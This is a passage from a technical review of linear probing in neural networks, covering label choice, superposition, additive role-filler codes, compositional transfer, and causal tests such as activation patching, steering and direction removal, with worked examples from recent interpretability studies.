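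The choice of labels can matter as much for an ordinary probe. Lee and colleagues describe an experiment with a model trained on moves in the board game Othello. Linear probes trained to classify stones as black or white were right 62% to 75% of the time. When the labels were "mine" and "yours", accuracy reached 99%. A researcher who had tried only the colours might have concluded that the model did not represent the board linearly.

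A linear probe can also fail when the code is additive. This can happen in superposition, where a model represents more features than it has dimensions. Suppose five features have vectors of length 1 in a plane, spaced 72 degrees apart, and at most two are present at a time. The activation is the sum of the vectors for the features that are present. Each of the 16 combinations gives a different point, so no information is lost. But the vectors for features 2 and 5 sum to 0.62 times the vector for feature 1. This point is surrounded by the points for which feature 1 is present, so no straight line can separate it from them. A linear probe for feature 1 must therefore make at least one error.

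*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) treats linear representation and linear access as separate claims. It proves that nonlinear decoding can do better than linear decoding. But even when every feature must be linearly readable, the number of features that fit can grow exponentially with the number of neurons.

### Does the architecture require linear codes?

Saurez, Lee and Har (2026), in *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, argue that linear probes succeed because of how transformers are built. Components such as the attention heads and the final output step read activations through matrices. Suppose a component detects France by computing w·h, where h is the activation. If two prompts give the same value of w·h, their activations can differ only in directions perpendicular to w. The component therefore receives information about France only along w, in every context.

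This result follows almost directly from the definitions, because the theorem covers only features that a linear component can already decode. It explains why such a feature has the same direction everywhere, but not why a model would read a given feature linearly. Feed-forward layers apply a nonlinear function after their first matrix, so they could use a curved code. There may also be very little variance along the direction w, and then the argument supports only the weak form of the hypothesis.

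Saurez and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer to divide numbers modulo 97, replacing the linear output matrix with a small nonlinear network. The model was right about 95% of the time, but a linear probe on the same activations was right only about 20% of the time. In some training runs, though, the model arranged its number embeddings in a circle, and the linear probe succeeded too. So a model with a nonlinear output can store information in a form that a linear probe mostly can't read, but it doesn't always do so.

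A language model's output matrix is linear, but it is applied only to the last layer. Lee and colleagues point out that the earlier proofs they review also cover only the last layer, while experiments tend to find the clearest linear structure in the middle layers.

Saurez and colleagues also predict that a word provides the direction for its own concept, so the activation at "France" should resemble the activations for descriptions such as "the country of the Eiffel Tower". They compared class names with descriptions in each attention head of LLaMA3-8B. In 91.5% of heads for countries and 97.6% for animals, names were more similar on average to descriptions of their own class than to those of other classes. This is encouraging for probes on new wordings, but a higher average similarity does not mean that a probe would classify most descriptions correctly.

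### Calculating a probe from a theory of the code

An activation that simply added up the concepts in a sentence could not distinguish "the actor will see the chef" from "the chef will see the actor". Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, propose a code that can. It binds each content word, or filler, to its role in the sentence by multiplying their vectors. If f is the vector for "actor" and r the vector for "subject", then frᵀ is a matrix that stands for the actor as subject. The activation is approximately

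h ≈ W vec(Σ fᵢrᵢᵀ) + b,

where vec writes the entries of the matrix as one long vector, and W and b adapt it to the model.

This formula yields a linear probe for the subject of the sentence. The researcher subtracts b and multiplies by an approximate inverse of W to recover the sum of matrices, then multiplies this sum by a vector u chosen so that r·u is 1 for the subject role and 0 for the others. This leaves only the subject's filler. Comparing the result with the vectors for all fillers gives a score for each word. Every step is linear, so the steps combine into a single matrix of probe weights.

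Zhang and McCoy fitted this code to sentences of the form "the actor will see the chef", with 77 occupations and five verbs, in three language models and three embedding models. They then calculated probes from the code without training them, and these largely matched the accuracy of trained probes. The method still needs labels, because fitting the code uses the subject, verb and object of each sentence. The subject and object probes used the same vector for "actor", which suggests that the models represent a word partly the same way in both roles.

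The fit of the code is a kind of reverse R², since it measures how well the attributes predict the activation. It was above 0.90 for the embedding models and above 0.60 for the language models, much higher than for the vision models. But the sentences differed only in three words, so those words determined all the variation in the activation. A score of 0.60 means that the three words' separate contributions, added together, explain 60% of that variation. The rest comes from how the words combine or from a poor fit. Three words would explain far less in ordinary text, where much more varies.

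Linear probes have also missed part of an apparently additive code. Zhang and McCoy trained small recurrent networks to copy or reverse sequences of six numbers. When they replaced a network's activation with an approximation built from the additive code, the output was still correct 99.97% of the time on average. Yet in two of the three types of network, linear probes could not reliably identify the number at some positions, possibly because W compresses the sum of matrices into so few dimensions that a linear map cannot undo the compression.

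### Testing combinations that were absent from training

A researcher can test whether attributes combine by addition without measuring variance, by training a probe on some combinations of attributes and testing it on others. The invented data set ties each relation to one domain, but suppose that it also had questions about the founder and the founding year of companies and universities. An activation might have these two coordinates:

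| Domain | Founder | Founding year |
|---|---|---|
| Company | (1, 0) | (−1, 0) |
| University | (0, 1) | (0, −1) |

A probe with weights (1, 1) gives every founder question a score of 1 and every year question a score of −1. If it is trained on both domains, it will also work for companies and universities that were not in the training set. But the second coordinate doesn't help a probe that is trained only on companies, so that probe's weights are (1, 0). It gives every university question a score of 0, and its accuracy on those questions is 50%.

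Holding out subjects would not reveal this difference. It tests whether companies resemble other companies, and universities other universities. Holding out a combination tests whether the same direction distinguishes founder questions from year questions in both domains. An additive code has such a direction, because

h = μ + u(domain) + v(relation)

makes the difference between the two relations the same vector in every domain.

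Additivity alone does not guarantee high accuracy, because u(domain) may shift the scores. Suppose founder questions about companies score 1 and year questions −1, and every question about a university scores 1.5 higher. The university scores are 2.5 and 0.5, both positive, so the probe always predicts "founder" and is right half the time, although the AUROC is 1. Subtracting each domain's mean activation removes the shift if both relations are equally common in each domain. Kutluozen and colleagues subtracted the mean of each visual style for this reason. The shift also disappears if the domain vectors are perpendicular to the probe's weights.

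In *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026) prove that perfect transfer requires both properties. The activation must be a sum of one vector per attribute value, and the difference vectors of different attributes must be perpendicular. The theorem covers attributes with two values each and linear probes trained by gradient descent. It assumes that the probes classify all combinations correctly and give the same probabilities whichever permitted set of combinations they are trained on. For k attributes, a permitted set may consist of just one combination and the k others that differ from it in a single attribute, so 11 of the 1,024 combinations are enough for ten attributes.

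Real probes do not transfer perfectly, so the theorem does not apply to them exactly. Uselis and colleagues therefore measured how closely transfer is related to additivity. They trained linear probes for vision models on 10% of the attribute combinations in three image data sets and tested them on combinations not used in training. To measure additivity, they estimated a vector for each attribute value by averaging the activations over all images with that value, then calculated how much of the variance in the activations the sums of these vectors explained. The R² was 0.4 to 0.6 for pretrained models and 0.12 to 0.42 for random ones. Models with a higher R² were also more accurate on new combinations in all three data sets.

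This is reasonable evidence that additivity and transfer are related, though better models may do better on both. It is not evidence that the attributes are main directions, because Uselis and colleagues first discarded every direction the probes did not use and rescaled the rest. In the example with 100 coordinates, a probe could transfer perfectly to new combinations if the domain always used the same coordinate, even though that coordinate accounted for only 1% of the variance.

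Transfer to new combinations of attributes does not show that the model has learned anything. Kutluozen and colleagues held out half of the combinations of two attributes in 3D Shapes, a dataset of images of simple objects. The R² on the held-out combinations was 0.95 for the pretrained DINOv3 model and 0.96 for the same architecture with random weights.

The evidence for language models is thinner and does not concern relation probes. *Rift* (2026) describes a probe that distinguishes honest answers from lies in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. The researchers trained it on 12 facts from one subject (geography, science or history) and tested it on each of the other two. The AUROC was 1.000 in all six cases, but they caution that the probe may have detected a surface structure shared by the lies in all three subjects. A nuisance attribute present in every domain will transfer as well as the target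 does.

Other probes have transferred less well. *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) tested five models and found that in all of them, fewer probes succeeded when the training and test sentences were in different languages, although the size of the drop varied a lot. The paper interprets the remaining transfer as evidence that grammaticality is a major dimension of the activations in some models. Transfer between languages suggests a shared direction, but a reverse R² would test more directly whether that direction is a major one.

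A low score on a new combination may also mean that the new questions are harder. As with new wordings, the researcher can settle this by training a second probe, this time on both companies and universities. The second probe should have as many training subjects as the company-only probe, and the researcher should test both on the same held-out universities.

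## Does the model use what the probe reads?

A probe can read an attribute perfectly even if the model would give the same answers without that information. Residual connections often keep information from an early layer readable in later ones, whether or not any later component uses it. For example, the vision-language models that Fedzechkina and colleagues tested kept details of a picture that were not needed to answer the question.

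To find out whether a model uses an attribute, a researcher has to change the activation and see whether the output changes. Elazar and colleagues introduced one such test in 2021, amnesic probing, which removes the information that a probe has found. In the same year, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy asked in *Probing the Probing Paradigm* whether high probing accuracy means that an attribute matters for a task. Lu, Wang and Huang (2026) cite them in *Encoded but Not Decoded* for the point that accuracy alone does not establish that an attribute matters.

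### Three interventions

Each intervention changes the activation at a chosen layer and token, lets the remaining layers run as usual, and compares the output with that of an unchanged run.

To remove a direction, the researcher fits a probe on the training subjects, then subtracts the part of each test activation that lies along the probe's weights, as in the second step of INLP. If the model uses that direction, its answers should get worse. Removing a random direction shows how much an arbitrary edit worsens the answers.

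To replace an activation, the researcher needs two prompts, such as "The capital of France is" and "The capital of Peru is". The researcher runs the Peru prompt, stores the activation at "Peru", and writes it over the activation at "France" in a run of the other prompt. If the model now answers "Lima", the activation contained what the model needed to identify the country. This method is called activation patching, and a common measure of its effect is

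E = (p_patched − p_target) / (p_source − p_target).

For example, p could be the probability of "Lima", measured in the patched run, the France run (the target) and the Peru run (the source). E is 0 if the patch has no effect and 1 if it has the full effect.

To add a direction, which researchers often call steering, the researcher computes the mean activations μ_a and μ_b of two classes and changes each activation to

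h′ = h + α(μ_b − μ_a) / ‖μ_b − μ_a‖.

The number α sets the strength. The researcher tries several strengths and counts how often the model's answer changes from class a to class b, then compares these counts with those for random directions of the same length. The probe's weights can also serve as the direction.

Removing or adding a direction tests only that direction, while replacing an activation transfers everything in it, so the results can disagree. For example, an activation might be (T, T + n), where T is 1 for a person and 0 for a country, and n is a little noise. The probe uses the first coordinate because it has no noise, but the model treats a subject as a person if the second coordinate is above 0.5.

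| Intervention | Before | After | Model treats the subject as |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the probe's direction for Marie Curie | (1, 0.9) | (0, 0.9) | A person, as before |
| Add the probe's direction for France | (0, 0.1) | (1, 0.1) | A country, as before |
| Replace France's activation with Marie Curie's | (0, 0.1) | (1, 0.9) | A person instead of a country |

The model uses the domain in this example, but not the copy that the probe reads. Replacing the activation reveals that the model uses something in which the two subjects differ, though it does not show that this is the domain. It could also be the length of the name. A narrower patch copies only the part of the source activation along the probe's weights w:

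h′ = h_target + [w·(h_source − h_target) / ‖w‖²] w.

In the example, this would change only the first coordinate and have no effect on the model.

### Readable early, effective late

Okamoto and Sarti (2026), in *Encoded Early, Used Late*, studied an attribute that the model has to infer. They had Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct play both sides of 28 conversations about planning a research project. The characters ranged from a high-school student to a professor and never stated their credentials. A probe had to identify which of four levels of expertise the partner had from the activation just before the model's next reply.

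Accuracy peaked at 79% at layer 8 of 80 and was near the 25% chance level by layer 40. A classifier that used simple features of the text, such as sentence length and the share of questions, scored 32%. A probe that read only the speaker's own level could score 43%, because half of the professors' partners were also professors and half of the researchers' partners were also researchers. The peak is well above both figures, but it comes from only 56 instances, two per conversation.

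Okamoto and Sarti then took 48 pairs of conversations that differed in the partner's level of expertise. They replaced the activation from one conversation with the activation from the other. The effect E was 0.01 at layer 8, 0.86 at layer 36 and above 0.90 from layer 40. They conclude that the model represents expertise well before this representation has any influence on the output.

The experiment supports a weaker conclusion, because E measured the confidence of a probe at the last layer, not the model's answers. The partner's level can hardly be decoded from late layers, so this probe may have responded to other differences between the conversations. A late patch also replaces most of what the last layer contains at that position, which pushes E towards 1 whatever the content. Okamoto and Sarti found that random vectors of the same length had no comparable effect, but a random vector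 would not make one conversation resemble another, so this control does not show that expertise was responsible.

The effect on the model's output was small. Late patches changed about one in three of the five most likely next tokens, but Okamoto and Sarti report that the KL divergence between the patched and unpatched distributions was on the order of 10⁻⁸. By Pinsker's inequality, the change in any token's probability is at most the square root of half the divergence, here about 0.01 percentage points. If the reported divergence is right, the patches mostly reordered tokens that were very unlikely or almost tied.

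The patch at layer 8 may also have failed because the partner's messages were still in the prompt. Later layers could attend to them again and override the patch, even if the model does use expertise.

Khan, P and Shaik (2026), in *Deneb-Vritra*, found this pattern in Laya, a model with 421 million parameters that chooses among answer options. Each option has a name and a description, and the model scores the option at a marker token in front of it. To see which part the model relies on, they moved each name to another option's description. Their fine-tuned version followed the name instead of the description on 58.8% of 951 questions.

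They then copied activations from a run with the original names into the run with the moved names. The table shows how much of the correct option's lead over its best competitor this restored, for two of the four sets of options.

| Activations replaced | Layer 8 | Layer 12 | Layer 16 | Layer 20 | Layer 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Markers | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.70 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| Name tokens | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.66 | 0.21 | 0.00 |

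A probe could identify an option's name at its marker with at least 90% accuracy from layer 0 onward, but replacing the markers had almost no effect up to layer 12. The moved names were still in the prompt, and information from them reached the markers again in the middle layers. After that, correcting the name tokens no longer helped. An attribute can therefore be readable at a token many layers before a patch at that token makes a difference, even when the model depends on the attribute.

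### A removal that changed nothing

Khan and colleagues also tried to remove the name with a probe. They trained the probe on two sets of options to recognise the marker with the correct name, and tested it on two other sets whose names and descriptions were not in its training data. For the fine-tuned model, its AUROC reached 0.94. They then removed the probe's direction from every marker in four consecutive layers. On the held-out sets, the model followed the name for 75.0% of questions both before and after the removal, for all six groups of layers they tried.

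The model did use the names. When Khan and colleagues blocked attention from each marker to its own name in layers 14 to 17, the rate fell from 75.0% to 19.4%. Accuracy with the original names hardly changed (90.3% before and 90.0% after), so the blocking had not simply damaged the model.

The removal was too weak to be informative. It changed the score difference between the competing options by an average of 0.11, whereas that difference had a standard deviation of 18.0 across questions. Removing a random direction changed it more, by 0.20. Khan and colleagues therefore draw no conclusion from the 0.0-point change. They suspect that the activations vary little along the probe's direction, as in the earlier example of an almost perfect probe that uses only 1% of the variance.

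### Information missing from the answers

Some studies compare the accuracy of a probe with the accuracy of the model's own answers before they intervene. Liang, Cheng and Wajid (2026), in *Decodable but Not Actionable*, gave eight language models text descriptions of engineering sketches, with the positions and sizes of lines, circles and other elements. A probe had to identify which constraint, such as "parallel" or "tangent", the designer had placed on a pair of elements, if any. The probes' training and test sets shared no sketches.

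The probes' F1, averaged over the eight classes, ranged from 0.683 to 0.725. When the models completed the label themselves, they scored between 0.028 and 0.344, where chance is 0.125. Mistral-7B output "Coincident" for 99.8% of pairs. Correcting for each model's bias toward certain labels raised the scores only to between 0.142 and 0.380.

This comparison favours the probes, which learned the labels from thousands of examples while the models received none. A designer need not add a "parallel" constraint to every pair of parallel lines, so identifying the geometry correctly is not enough to predict which constraints the designer chose. Liang and colleagues fine-tuned three of the models on 400 labelled pairs, which raised their scores from 0.089–0.141 to 0.637–0.699. Probes trained on the same 400 pairs scored 0.611–0.627. The models may have needed little more than exposure to the task,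 but fine-tuning can also change the activations, so this does not prove that the original activations held the information in a usable form.

Liang and colleagues also added the direction from "no constraint" to "parallel" in the same three models. At the greatest strength, the answer changed to "parallel" in 0% to 7.0% of cases, compared with 0.5% to 8.2% for random directions. In another test, they added noise to one element, and restoring its original activation at layer 4 brought back 75% to 84% of the probe's original predictions. This shows that the noise had reached the probe through that element's activation, but not that the model uses the relation when it answers, because the test measured the probe's predictions and not the model's answers.

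Lu and colleagues tested seven models on 48 sentences in English, Chinese and German, asking who is meant to act in each. For example, Mary is meant to leave in "John told Mary to leave", but John is in "John promised Mary to leave". The largest gap in the study was for Qwen3-0.6B Instruct, which answered only 25.0% of questions about the "promised" type correctly, while the best probe identified the right person in 90.3% of these sentences.

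The probe may have learned much less than this suggests, because the verb alone determines the answer. It could memorise that "promised" goes with the first person named and "told" with the second, without reading any information about who will leave. Lu and colleagues checked this with a verb-disjoint split, in which no test verb appears in training. German had only one verb of the "promised" type, so when that verb was held out, the only training examples of this type were in English and Chinese. Accuracy on the "promised" type fell by at least 30 points in all six smaller models, including the one with the largest gap.

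Only Qwen3-14B Instruct passed the check. With one set of inputs, its probe scored 95.8% on the "promised" type in the ordinary test and 94.4% on unseen verbs. The model was right 79.2% of the time when answering a question and 58.3% when choosing a paraphrase. But in two other formats, where Lu and colleagues averaged the results over both orders of the options, it was right for 93.8% and 95.8% of the same sentences. The model's answers can therefore be about as accurate as the probe's, depending on the format of the question.

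Adding the probe's direction to the activations of the 0.6B model did not change any of the 32 answers that Lu and colleagues examined. Replacing activations was more effective. At layer 26, activations from correctly answered sentences corrected wrong answers 37 percentage points more often than activations from wrongly answered ones. This was ten layers after the probe's best layer, layer 16. In the 14B model, the most effective layer for replacement was also ten layers after the probe's best one, while in two models without instruction tuning the two layers differed by at most two.

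Lu and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning moves the form of the information usable by the model to later layers. The evidence is limited. The probe for the 0.6B model failed the verb check, so layer 16 may only be where the verb is easiest to read. They did not test a version of the 14B model without instruction tuning.

### Does linear readability predict what a model can learn?

Other experiments suggest that linearly readable information can affect a model's behavior. Adding directions from the Polar Probe changed the probabilities of a model's answers. Ravfogel and colleagues' small models could use embeddings calculated from a linear map to answer questions about invented facts. *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It* (Mehri and Schütze, 2026) provides another kind of evidence, from pretrained models and held-out subjects.

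The experiment starts with a relation the model already knows, such as the continent of a place, and gives each answer an arbitrary new label. Europe might become "crab" and Asia "zebra". The model is then fine-tuned on the new labels for some places, presented as emblems in a fictional novel, without any mention of continents. If the model learns that the emblem of Paris is a crab, it should also choose "crab" for Munich, which was not in the fine-tuning data.

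Before fine-tuning, Mehri and Schütze measure how well a linear probe can predict the original answers from the activation at the last subject token. They use only the subjects intended for fine-tuning, and they cross-validate so that the probe is always tested on subjects it was not trained on. The probe receives only the first 16 principal components of each activation, which limits how much it can memorise.

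Mehri and Schütze tested 70 relations in 11 models with 2 to 27 billion parameters. Within each model, the probe's accuracy before fine-tuning correlated at 0.87 to 0.92 with the fine-tuned model's accuracy on held-out subjects. The model's ability to recall the original facts was a weaker predictor, with a correlation of 0.63 to 0.74. After they controlled for recall, the number of answers, the number of subjects and how often the subjects occur in text, the probe's correlation was still 0.70 to 0.82. Replacing the animals used as labels with words from 13 other categories made little difference in one model, where the correlation stayed between 0.91 and 0.93.

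The probe also helps to predict models' mistakes about individual subjects, not just which relations are easy. If a model chooses "zebra" for Munich, it has in effect put Munich in Asia. The probe's top three answers for each subject accounted for 21.5% of such errors, compared with 8.8% when Mehri and Schütze shuffled the wrong answers among subjects. The pretrained model's own top three answers accounted for 11.5%, compared with 7.3% after shuffling.

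This is strong evidence that linear readability predicts how the new learning spreads, but it does not prove that readability causes the spread, because Mehri and Schütze measured readability without changing it. The probe and the fine-tuned model also learn to sort the same subjects into the same groups, so anything that makes these groups easy to learn could help both. For example, the activations for European places may lie close together. A method that gave Munich the label of its nearest neighbour would then succeed too, and might make similar mistakes, even though it does not use a linear boundary.

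A causal test would change how linearly readable a relation is while keeping recall the same. This may be possible with small models like those of Ravfogel and colleagues, because the ones with fixed random embeddings memorised facts that a linear map could not read. A researcher could train models with and without fixed embeddings on facts where many subjects share an answer, then fine-tune both on new labels. If only the model with readable facts applied the labels to held-out subjects, the case for a causal effect would be much stronger.

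Even that result would be about learning, because Mehri and Schütze's fine-tuning changes all the model's weights. A model could start using a linear direction during fine-tuning that it did not use to answer questions before.

### What an intervention can miss

An intervention can fail because the model has another copy of the information or reads it in several places. When Khan and colleagues blocked attention to the names in a single layer, the share of answers that followed the name fell by at most 41 percentage points. Blocking it in layers 14 to 17 together lowered the share by 51 points, from 66.9% to 16.2% across all four sets of options. Disabling any one of the 448 attention heads, by replacing its output with an average, lowered the share by no more than 8.8 points, so a researcher who tested only single heads could conclude that the names hardly mattered.

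A stronger signal can also hide the use of a weaker one. Khan and colleagues fine-tuned another version of Laya on data with randomised names, and it followed the name for only 11.2% of questions. Blocking attention to the names lowered this only to 4.7%, but blocking attention to the descriptions instead raised it to 55.9%. The model was still using the names, but the descriptions had usually outweighed them.

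A successful intervention can also be misleading, because it may work by damaging the model. Disabling the 80 heads with the largest effect on the name shortcut reduced it from 75.0% to 29.4% on the held-out sets. But accuracy with the original names also fell, from 90.3% to 41.9%, so these heads must do much more than read names. Disabling 80 random heads lowered this accuracy only to 85.2%.

Adding a direction can push an activation far outside its normal range. Suppose values along a direction average −1 for people and +1 for countries, with a standard deviation of 0.2 in each group. Adding 2 gives an average person the value of an average country. Adding 10 gives a value of 9, which is 40 standard deviations above the average country, and the model's response to such a value is weak evidence of how it normally works. Lu and colleagues saw signs of this problem at strengths of 3 or more,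 where their edits pushed every answer towards whichever option the model favoured under a heavy disturbance, regardless of the sentence.

Replacing an activation with one from another prompt keeps that activation realistic, but its combination with the other activations may still be one that did not occur in training. If a researcher replaces the activation at "France" in layer 15 with one for Peru, the later token "is" may already contain information about France from earlier layers. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that all their interventions create activations that did not occur in training, and that other methods might place the layer boundaries a layer or two earlier or later.

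An intervention is most informative when the researcher can predict a specific new answer. With the invented data set, a researcher could use only the training countries to estimate the direction from capital questions to currency questions at the last prompt token. The researcher would then run "The capital of Peru is", with Peru as a held-out country, and set the activation's value along that direction to its value for the currency question. If the answer changed from "Lima" to "sol", damage would be an unlikely explanation, because "sol" fits both the new relation and the original country. If the answer stayed the same, the researcher could make the same edit at several layers at once, and then replace the whole activation. If only the full replacement worked, the model would be using some difference between the two questions that the probe's direction does not capture.
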